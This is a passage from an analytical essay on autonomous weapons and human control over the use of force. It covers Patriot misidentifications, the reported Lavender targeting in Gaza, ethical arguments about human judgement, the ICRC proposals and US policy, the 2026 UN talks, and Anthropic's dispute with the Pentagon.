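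Central Command's summary describes the error differently. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident". The newspaper says the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account.

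If the Post is right, people mistakenly decided to fire. In Hawley's version, nobody decided to fire, even though commanders had added the standby step so that a person would make that decision. In Central Command's account, the operators also treated the second battery's report as confirmation, although that battery had the same kind of radar and software, so its report was hardly independent.

An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. A person in this position can be blamed for an attack without having had much control over it.

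The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriots had also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so somebody could be killed even if the error rate were tiny. This is the same base-rate problem that arises in identifying civilians.

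The Board blamed faulty identification equipment and poor links between air defence systems as well as the Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol. It recommended giving operators more control. The US Air Force had already gone further after the Hornet's loss, forbidding any Patriot to fire without its specific permission. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot at, but Hawley objects that the rule in effect took the Patriots out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

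### Too much trust, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, blames it for the Patriot shootdowns and warns that having a person "notionally" in the loop is not enough. She also blames it for the *Vincennes* disaster, saying the crew trusted the ship's Aegis system too much to challenge it.

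The *Vincennes* is a poor example of people trusting a machine too much, because Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and the crew would have done better to trust it. An approver therefore has to know when to doubt the machine. A general instruction to be sceptical could make approvers less likely to accept the machine's mistakes but more likely to reject correct information.

The best-known military experiment on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect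 levelled off among those who knew the most.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course might make an operator worse at catching the machine's mistakes. That would fit Hawley's complaint that after the Gulf War of 1991 the army cut the training and experience of its Patriot crews while relying more on automation. But Horowitz and Kahn measured how much people already knew about AI and did not assign them to learn more, so the experiment cannot show that training causes the change. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer.

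A laboratory task also leaves out most of the boredom of operating a real weapon. An American general told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot operator's shift was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at staying alert for so long while keeping track of their surroundings. He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official rules require.

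### Twenty seconds for each name

A Patriot crew may have only a minute to decide because missiles are fast. The people who reportedly approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, had more choice about how long to spend on each one.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the main account and is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. The army used it to find junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom it had not routinely tracked before the war.

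About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice. His approvals were subject to a separate assessment of how many civilians the strike might kill.

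The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, so this check could catch errors of that kind. It would miss the error B. called the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 30 of those 100 were women. A perfect check of sex would remove the 30 women, but 70 of the remaining 970 targets, or about 7%, would still be errors.

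The 90% figure is also weaker than it sounds. Affiliation with Hamas is not the legal test, because a person can work for the organisation without having a combat function. One officer complained that the training data included civil defence workers. B. said that on days with too few targets, the army lowered the score at which it would attack. A sample taken at one threshold reveals little about the people added at a lower one, who are presumably less likely to be militants. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who say that the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement".

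The shortage of time was partly a matter of policy. An officer who defended the short checks told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. A team of 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer checks in just over a fortnight. Twenty minutes might not be enough to establish somebody's status, but an analyst could ask who was using the phone.

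The Israeli military disputes much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

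Part of the contradiction may arise because officers under pressure skip checks that a directive requires. That cannot explain the disagreement over what the software does. The strongest evidence against the military on that point is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that the army had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. His lecture supports Abraham's description of the technology, but not the claim about 20-second checks, which rests on anonymous interviews.

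The military had also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in an earlier statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Analysts could still have checked each target carefully. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

B. preferred the machine for a reason close to Arkin's. Everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and he had "more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend". He may have been right about the soldier, but the machine's lack of anger could not correct the policy it was used to carry out. People had written that policy, and the officers told Abraham that it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

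### Make the control real, or give it up

Kania, the Defense Science Board, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want armies to make human control effective. Some steps are straightforward, such as showing operators past false alarms, giving them a separate source of information, and designing software that displays reasons for and against an attack. After 2003, the US Army began training Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were still too short.

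An army could also test whether its approvers are exercising judgement by adding invented targets to the queue, some of them plainly civilians, and counting how many the officer rejects. Counting rejections of real targets is not enough, because if 90% of a list is correct and an officer rejects one name in ten at random, the remaining names will still be about 90% correct. If B.'s description of his work is accurate, he would have approved any invented target who was a man.

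Supporters of autonomous weapons can draw the opposite conclusion, that nominal human control is worse than a well-tested machine. An operator who approves targets without judging them saves nobody, and having one can make an army complacent. Commanders may skip tests because they assume the operator will catch errors, while the operator assumes somebody has tested the system. Hawley saw something like this with the Patriot, which officials insisted met the requirement for "positive human control" even when that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

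This seems right as a criticism of nominal control, but neither case is evidence for removing the person. The RAF said the Tornado had met every criterion for being attacked, so a Patriot in automatic mode would presumably have fired too. Without B., Lavender would have produced the same list, except that it would have included women. Neither machine was well tested for the job it was doing, so anyone who prefers a well-tested machine to a person with only nominal control still has to produce such a machine. The best candidates are systems that shoot down ballistic missiles, because their targets are distinctive and there is often no time for an unhurried human decision anyway.

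Hawley's view poses problems for both sides of the debate. He calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". But he also warned the army against using the automatic mode in crowded airspace, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The conclusion consistent with both points is to use such a weapon only where its operator will not need to correct its mistakes.

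### Deciding before the weapon is switched on

People can exercise judgement before the final decision to fire. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO chooses targets in six phases, starting with a commander's objectives and moving on to the selection of targets and then of weapons, with people exercising control throughout. On Ekelhof's approach, whether people have made the important choices along the way matters more than whether somebody approves the final shot.

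People could set the area, the hours and the type of target, and leave a machine to find and attack whatever fits. With Lavender, as Abraham describes it, software picked the individuals and a person then gave brief approval. The first arrangement counts as an autonomous weapon and the second only as decision support, even though the first may involve far more human judgement.

Planning ahead gives people time, access to lawyers and to other sources of intelligence, and a real chance to say no. But the planners never see the person the weapon attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore think planning ahead helps little with targets that nobody knew about in advance, and is deeply problematic where civilians are present.

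The Patriot cases suggest that advance limits on where a machine may fire are more dependable than limits on the type of target. A limit on type works only if the machine can recognise the type. The Tornado fitted a description that was too broad, and the Hornet was shot down because the system detected a ballistic missile where there was none. A limit on place requires only the object's location. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a Patriot that could not fire into such a corridor would not have shot down the Tornado, even after misclassifying it.

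On land, limiting where a weapon can attack protects civilians only if somebody can be confident that none are in the area and that none will arrive before the weapon stops. That confidence may be possible for half an hour at a minefield or a trench line. In a town, an instruction to attack armed men in one district until midnight would include a shopkeeper who keeps a rifle, and the commander who approved it would have no way of noticing him.

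De-escalation is harder still to plan for, because the commander would have to foresee how the other side might try to calm things down. In the example of the disputed strait, both governments could have set sensible areas and hours and still had their minute of fighting. They could also limit how many times their drones may fire before a person must renew permission. That would restore some of the delay, provided the person has enough time and information to refuse.

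## Whether the argument survives if machines do better

Suppose an army shows, in conditions close to combat, that a machine misidentifies fewer civilians and calms more confrontations than its soldiers do. The machine would pass Arkin's test, and the present-limits claim would be false wherever those conditions hold. The permanent-limits claim would be false too. A sceptic could still doubt that a result from a guarded border applies to a crowded market, or worry that identical machines will make their rarer mistakes all at once. But further testing could settle those doubts in the machine's favour.

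Existing law would not support either claim. In a 2018 talk about *Army of None*, Scharre said that the laws of war deal with effects on the battlefield and do not require a human to make targeting decisions. He thought a machine would struggle to meet the legal standards in a crowded city, but that doubt is about ability and no longer applies if we suppose that machines do better.

Sparrow suggests that doing better than soldiers may not be enough, because the right standard for protecting civilians may be perfection. Soldiers who deliberately or carelessly kill two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse themselves by showing that others kill three. We can demand perfection of soldiers because they are always able to refrain from such killings, whereas an army that sends out a machine knows it will hit some civilians. This is persuasive about murder and carelessness, but much less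 so about honest mistakes, which nobody can decide not to make. The marines at Ramadi, for example, could not choose to know who was in the Opel. If honest mistakes kill three civilians when people choose the targets and two when machines do, it is hard to see why the third should die so that a person can make the decision. Sparrow answers that to reason this way is to judge conduct in war only by casualties, which he considers controversial.

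Anyone who still wants a human to decide therefore needs a reason that holds even when soldiers are worse at both tasks.

### Sparing someone the law lets you kill

In the spring of 2004, Scharre was in an American sniper team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A farmer had already noticed the soldiers when a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around them, glancing over often. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but later realised it came from a radio she was using to report their position to the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and the team killed some and drove off the rest. The gunfire brought out a crowd of unfriendly villagers, and the soldiers had to call for help to get away.

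Scharre writes in *Army of None* that killing the girl would have been legal, because she was taking part in hostilities, but wrong. When the team later discussed what to do differently next time, nobody raised the idea of shooting her. Scharre doubts that a robot would know when a killing is lawful but wrong.

The law is less clear than the story suggests. Stanford News (2019), reporting a talk in which Scharre described the mission, says that the rules of war would have labelled the girl an enemy combatant. Under Additional Protocol I, she was more likely a civilian who had lost her protection for as long as she was scouting. In its guidance on direct participation, the ICRC also says that attackers should use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky write that important states and commentators have largely rejected that part of the guidance.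 If the ICRC is right, the law may have protected the girl, and a machine that obeyed it would have spared her too.

The philosopher Michael Walzer collected clearer cases, often called the "naked soldier" stories. In each, a soldier sees an enemy who is bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, and decides not to shoot. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admits he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but says he held fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill such men. He thinks the refusals matter because they recognise that the enemy's life is worth as much as one's own.

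An army could answer by giving machines stricter rules than the law requires, such as never firing at anyone who looks like a child. Arkin's ethical governor already holds fire on some lawful targets. The girl is a fairly easy case for programmers because all the soldiers on the team agreed that she shouldn't be shot. A robot could also spare her at less risk, since it would endanger only itself, whereas the soldiers who left her alone soon had to fight for their lives. An enemy that learned of such a rule might send more children to scout, but the Taliban already seem to have been relying on soldiers' reluctance to shoot a child.

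Orwell's case is harder, because nobody would think to write a rule against shooting a man who is holding up his trousers. Software might learn this kind of mercy from examples, perhaps from soldiers' answers about whom they would spare in thousands of filmed scenes. But an army might not want its software to spare such a man. Orwell thought he was probably carrying a message to an officer, and the message could have helped to kill Orwell's comrades. Nobody has counted how often soldiers spare people in this way, so we can't say how many lives would be lost if they stopped.

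None of this supports the claim that identification needs a human. A machine that correctly recognised the girl as a scout would have been more dangerous to her than one that took her for a goatherd. The stories do concern de-escalation, since holding fire lowers the level of violence. But a machine better than soldiers at calming confrontations would have to hold fire against many lawful targets. It might still lack the mercy Orwell showed, which neither calmed a crisis nor helped his own side.

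### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky, who teach law in Jerusalem and Haifa, think the choice itself is worth keeping, whatever soldiers do with it. They assume for the sake of argument that machines comply with the law of war as well as people do, or better. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to.
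2. So even when an attack is lawful, somebody still has to choose whether to carry it out.
3. That choice matters to the dignity of both people involved. The soldier remains more than a cog in a machine, and the person in his sights can hope that he will change his mind.
4. An autonomous weapon with no human able to intervene attacks whatever fits its instructions, so nobody has that choice at the moment of attack.
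5. Using such a weapon therefore conflicts with the humanitarian ethos of the law, even if it never breaks a rule.

Compassion helps their case but is not essential to it, because they would value a soldier's choice to hold fire even if it were made on a whim. They accept that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken the argument. Such a machine would not clearly defeat the argument, because programmers would have decided in advance when it would hold fire.

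The main objection is that the same freedom permits massacre. A soldier who can spare a man he may lawfully kill can also shoot a prisoner. The soldiers and marines who admitted in 2006 that they had abused Iraqi civilians or damaged their property were using their discretion too. Shany and Shereshevsky quote Heller, who argues that anyone who cites compassion must also count the times when soldiers show none and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky think they can avoid this problem by valuing choice rather than kindness. That seems to make it worse, because valuing choice regardless of motive includes valuing cruel choices.

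They could reply that the law allows mercy and forbids murder, so only the freedom to be merciful deserves protection. The distinction is reasonable, but an army can't give a soldier one freedom without the other. Suppose that soldiers in one campaign spare 50 fighters whom they could lawfully kill, but unlawfully kill 20 civilians. Machines in their place would spare no fighters and unlawfully kill 5 civilians. Keeping the soldiers would save 50 fighters, but 15 more civilians would die. Someone who gave every life equal weight would keep the soldiers, while someone who thought civilians had a much stronger claim to protection might not. Both might choose the machines if the numbers were different.

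Discretion is most valuable when a government orders a massacre, because some soldiers may refuse. A machine that obeyed the law perfectly would always refuse. But the government could remove the rules that made it refuse, as with Arkin's governor, and no test of the machine could rule that out.

Shany and Shereshevsky also demand less of the human than many of their allies would. They consider a person in control if he or she can intervene at some point during the attack, and they care about the formal ability to choose, even under heavy pressure to agree with the machine. By that standard, the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets still had that ability. They treat the accuracy of such systems as a separate and serious problem. But a rule based only on their argument could allow careless approval of a bombing in a city while forbidding an unsupervised weapon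 that a commander had carefully confined to an empty desert.

They accept that if machines greatly outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering, this might outweigh the loss of choice. So their argument raises the standard a machine would have to meet, but a very good machine could still meet it.

The argument is connected to de-escalation, because soldiers must be free to hold fire if they are to calm a situation. But it would apply just as much if soldiers rarely used that freedom well, and it does not depend on their ability to recognise civilians, so it is a version of the claim in principle.

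### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's main argument concerns what an attacker owes to the person he kills. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that we must treat even an enemy as a person and not just as part of a situation to deal with. On this view, soldiers who ask whether somebody is a civilian acknowledge that the person may have a right not to be attacked, and so recognise his or her humanity. If an autonomous weapon picks the target, Sparrow says, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

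Sparrow then points out the weakness in his own argument. It treats the robot as the killer, but a robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the killer is the officer who launched it. That officer does not know exactly whom the weapon will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away or lays a mine that kills whoever steps on it. If officers can use those weapons and still respect their enemies, it is hard to explain why they couldn't do the same with a robot. He notes that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

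Sparrow's second defence is that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt, because it treats the person "like vermin". As evidence that many people share this view, he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill.

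Sparrow admits that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than their critics might like, though he still thinks it strong enough to justify a ban. But changing conventions could undermine that case. If machines became known for sparing civilians, people might come to think it more disrespectful to send a terrified 19-year-old with a rifle into somebody's street. Sparrow compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against chemical weapons and cluster munitions. If it succeeds, he says, we will think the ban recognised something that was true all along. But if the weapons became generally accepted, their supporters could also say that this acceptance recognised something that was true all along.

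It also matters whose opinion sets the convention. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. He replies that choosing between two threats to one's life is hardly free consent. That is a good reason to deny that their preference justifies the strikes. But his own argument relies on what people find disrespectful, and those who live under the weapons may judge this differently from people who answer a survey in safety. The drones in Pakistan had human pilots, so we cannot infer from this example what those civilians would think of autonomous ones.

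People who argue from dignity also disagree about where a human is needed. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, says that handing important moral reasoning to machines damages human dignity. He wants people to decide whenever military necessity conflicts with humanity, but he thinks human involvement is unnecessary where soldiers act mainly on instinct, such as in close-quarters combat. Ramos, who has fought in such combat, thinks it is where machines can least replace people. Saxon may be right that a soldier bursting into a room does little moral reasoning, but the room may contain a family, and then necessity and humanity conflict within a second or two.

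Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on machines misidentifying civilians, although he thinks respect underlies the rule of distinction. It would apply equally to a machine that never hit a civilian, because the enemy soldiers it killed would suffer the same disrespect. The argument has little to do with de-escalation either. It concerns how an attacker regards the enemy, and Sparrow could hold the same view about a war that nobody could calm.

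### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

A machine can make fewer mistakes per strike than soldiers do and still kill more civilians if it carries out enough strikes. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 10 of those strikes wrongly hit civilians. If machines halve the error rate to 5% but carry out 500 strikes, 25 strikes will wrongly hit civilians.

| Who carries out the strikes | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful strikes | Other strikes |
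|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Machines | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Machines | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Machines | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 |
| Machines | 500 | 2% | 10 | 490 |

Halving the error rate therefore reduces the number of wrongful strikes only if the total number of strikes less than doubles. Strikes on genuine targets also matter because they can kill people nearby, and in the main example they rise from 90 to 475.

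Autonomous weapons may lead to more strikes because they do not need an operator for each target, and software can find targets much faster than people can. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that armies that now use only some of the force the law permits could end up using all of it, against every lawful target, all the time. Sparrow adds that governments may start wars more readily when their own troops are safe, though he notes that this also applies to remotely controlled weapons. These are predictions, and a test of single shots could not check them, because the testers decide how many shots to take, while in a war that number may depend on how cheap and safe each shot is. A fair comparison would have to cover whole wars, including how often they start, how long they last and how many people die.

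Machines could also kill fewer civilians even if they carried out more wrongful strikes. If 10 wrongful bombings kill five civilians each, 50 civilians die, but if 25 wrongful strikes by small drones kill one civilian each, 25 die. This is why Wood's drone with a gun is attractive.

More strikes might also end a war sooner. Saxon quotes the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted during the American Civil War: "Sharp wars are brief." If the figures in the example are monthly, soldiers would make 120 wrongful strikes in a year-long war. Machines, at 25 a month, would make fewer only if they ended the war in less than 4.8 months. If it still lasted a year, they would make 300.

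A war might well be shorter if only one side had such machines. If both sides had them, neither might gain much, and the fighting could go on at the higher rate. Governments might also feel less pressure to make peace if few of their own soldiers were dying. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a research organisation that runs a podcast, Scharre said that people will probably have to suffer and die before wars can end politically. If he is right, destroying the other side's machines might not be enough to make it give up. No war between large autonomous forces has taken place, so nobody knows which of these effects would be stronger.

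This objection still concerns both of the original tasks. The error rate depends on how well the machine identifies civilians, and the number of strikes depends on whether anybody restrains the violence. But the objection does not show that a human has to choose each target. Armies could produce the same increase with remotely controlled drones or software that proposes targets, and could prevent it by limiting the number of strikes. Requiring a person's approval slows the strikes only if that person takes some time over each one.

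## What limits each side would put on delegation

The three readings of "need" lead to different rules.

| Reading | Rule that follows | Who wants something like it | If machines improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present limits | No use until tests show the machine is good enough | Arkin | The rule lapses |
| Permanent limits | No use in the settings where machines are bound to fail | Ramos, for close combat | The rule stays unless machines succeed in those settings |
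| In principle | No machine may select a person to attack | ICRAC | The rule stays |

Governments rarely propose rules this tidy, because they want support from other governments that have different reasons for limiting delegation. It is often unclear whether their rules would change if machines improved.

### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest.

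The ban on unpredictable weapons covers those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, so engineers could take a weapon outside the ban by making it predictable.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording that would forbid states from developing or using weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. The wording would still allow the Phalanx gun to shoot down missiles, but would ban a sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

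Better machines would weaken the first of these reasons but not the second, because a weapon that recognises people reliably would be more useful to a criminal or a repressive police force.

The moral objection would not change either. The ICRC has said that machines "will never be capable of embodying human conscience". No test measures conscience, so this permanent limit is effectively a claim of principle.

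The ICRC wants a rule limiting the remaining weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a weapon that recognises buses perfectly might still not detect the change. Better recognition would therefore not remove the reason for this rule, though better information about how objects are being used might.

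The ICRC points to earlier treaties that banned blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets before armies used them widely. But Arkin hopes robots will help soldiers tell civilians from fighters, which nobody expected those weapons to do. A ban on development could prevent the research that would show whether he is right, though armies could still do some of it by testing whether the same recognition software can block wrongful shots from weapons that soldiers fire.

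### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, bans neither autonomous weapons nor the targeting of people. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A person can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each target.

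The directive's safeguards mostly concern reliability. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, and it must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from review, and the Pentagon can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

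A better machine would pass these reviews more easily, and officials might decide it needed less human judgement. This flexibility is sensible, since a ship under missile attack and a marine at a checkpoint need different rules. But the directive sets no minimum, so Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define the judgement it expects. The Pentagon can also change the directive by itself, because it is a policy, not a law.

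### Leaving it to existing law

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said autonomous weapons could reduce harm. He also said human control matters, but that each state should choose what form it takes.

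This position is also based on reliability. Under existing law, whether a machine may be used depends on whether it can tell civilians from fighters, so supporters of this position do not need to predict how good machines will become.

Someone has to judge whether a particular machine is good enough, and if that is the government that built it, outsiders may never see the tests. Existing law also does not explicitly require a human to choose the target. A state commits itself to very little if it calls human control important but wants to define it alone.

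### What the experts agreed in September

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

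The draft had been more detailed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists its main requirements:

- a responsible chain of command
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission
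- a way to deactivate the weapon

Delegates disagreed about how much of this remained. Italy's delegate welcomed measures that put human judgement and control into practice, but Panama's regretted the loss of some practical guidance. France's delegate said the missing points included limits on a system changing its own mission.

Human Rights Watch had also urged governments to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegates instead referred to "control and human judgment". A government could read that phrase as allowing software limits to provide some of the control. Türkiye said in another United Nations transcript that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who chose the area and the hours beforehand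 might therefore satisfy the requirement.

The text treats human judgement as a means of complying with the law, and Russia, the United States and others got its reference to ethical considerations removed. That makes it closer to a rule about reliability than a rule based on principle, so a government with a very reliable machine could argue that it needed less human judgement. The final text also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which would have helped others check such a claim. According to the group's chair, it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

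Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the elements also leave out software that proposes targets to a person, such as the systems Israel used in Gaza. An army could follow every element and still spend only 20 seconds reviewing each name the software proposes.

### A week in Geneva

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. Ziegler (2026) noted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons.

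The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any one of them could block a decision under the convention's consensus rule. Russian objections over procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026). Head Topics reports that the United States wanted the next phase to last five years.

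Delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group will spend two years developing an "instrument", a term that covers both treaties and guidelines. The mandate refers to developing the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports.

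The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Both descriptions are fair, since the members agreed for the first time to produce an instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a vote in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. States used a separate process to write the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which binds its members even though the United States, Russia and China have not joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence what other armies consider acceptable, but it would not bind the governments most likely to build them.

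The compromise leaves open which reading of the argument the instrument will follow. Germany, for example, favours banning weapons entirely beyond human control and regulating the others. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not direct at all, so that ban might prohibit very little. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit far more, including weapons that work exactly as their commanders intend.

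### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same disagreement arose in early 2026 between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

On 26 February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until the next day to agree.

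Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a statement that evening. He said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were too unreliable to power them and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but said it had not accepted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors, and the company sued.

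Anthropic's objection on weapons is about the current limits of AI. Amodei did not say that a machine should never choose a human target, and his offer of joint research makes sense only if he thought the problem might be solvable. By his reasoning, a sufficiently reliable system with proper safeguards should remove the objection. His claim also concerns models like Claude, so it does not apply to a Phalanx gun.

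If both men meant what they said, neither wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon at the time, and Parnell did not argue that it was reliable enough to do so. They disagreed about who should decide when it could. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a private company having a veto over its operations. But "all lawful purposes" is a weaker limit than Parnell's assurance about human involvement, because the law does not clearly require a person to choose each target and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

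### A human rule for nuclear weapons only

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in 2022 that also covers actions critical to informing such a decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

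These commitments apply however well machines perform, so in form they resemble the claim in principle. Governments may still have made them for practical reasons, since nobody can test a machine on real nuclear crises. They are also political promises that outsiders cannot easily verify. A promise that covers only the final decision would not stop a government from relying on faulty software for its warnings, which was the danger Petrov faced.

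No comparable rule covers clashes between conventional forces, partly because such a rule would be a greater burden. Leaders already reserve nuclear decisions for themselves, so promising to keep doing so takes little away from them. But a ship's crew that had to seek approval before shooting down each missile might be killed before the approval came.

The boundary is also harder to draw. Using a nuclear weapon is a single, unmistakable event, but the imaginary clash in the disputed strait grew out of a radar signal, some jamming and a few extra drones. A rule would have to specify which of those steps needed a human decision.

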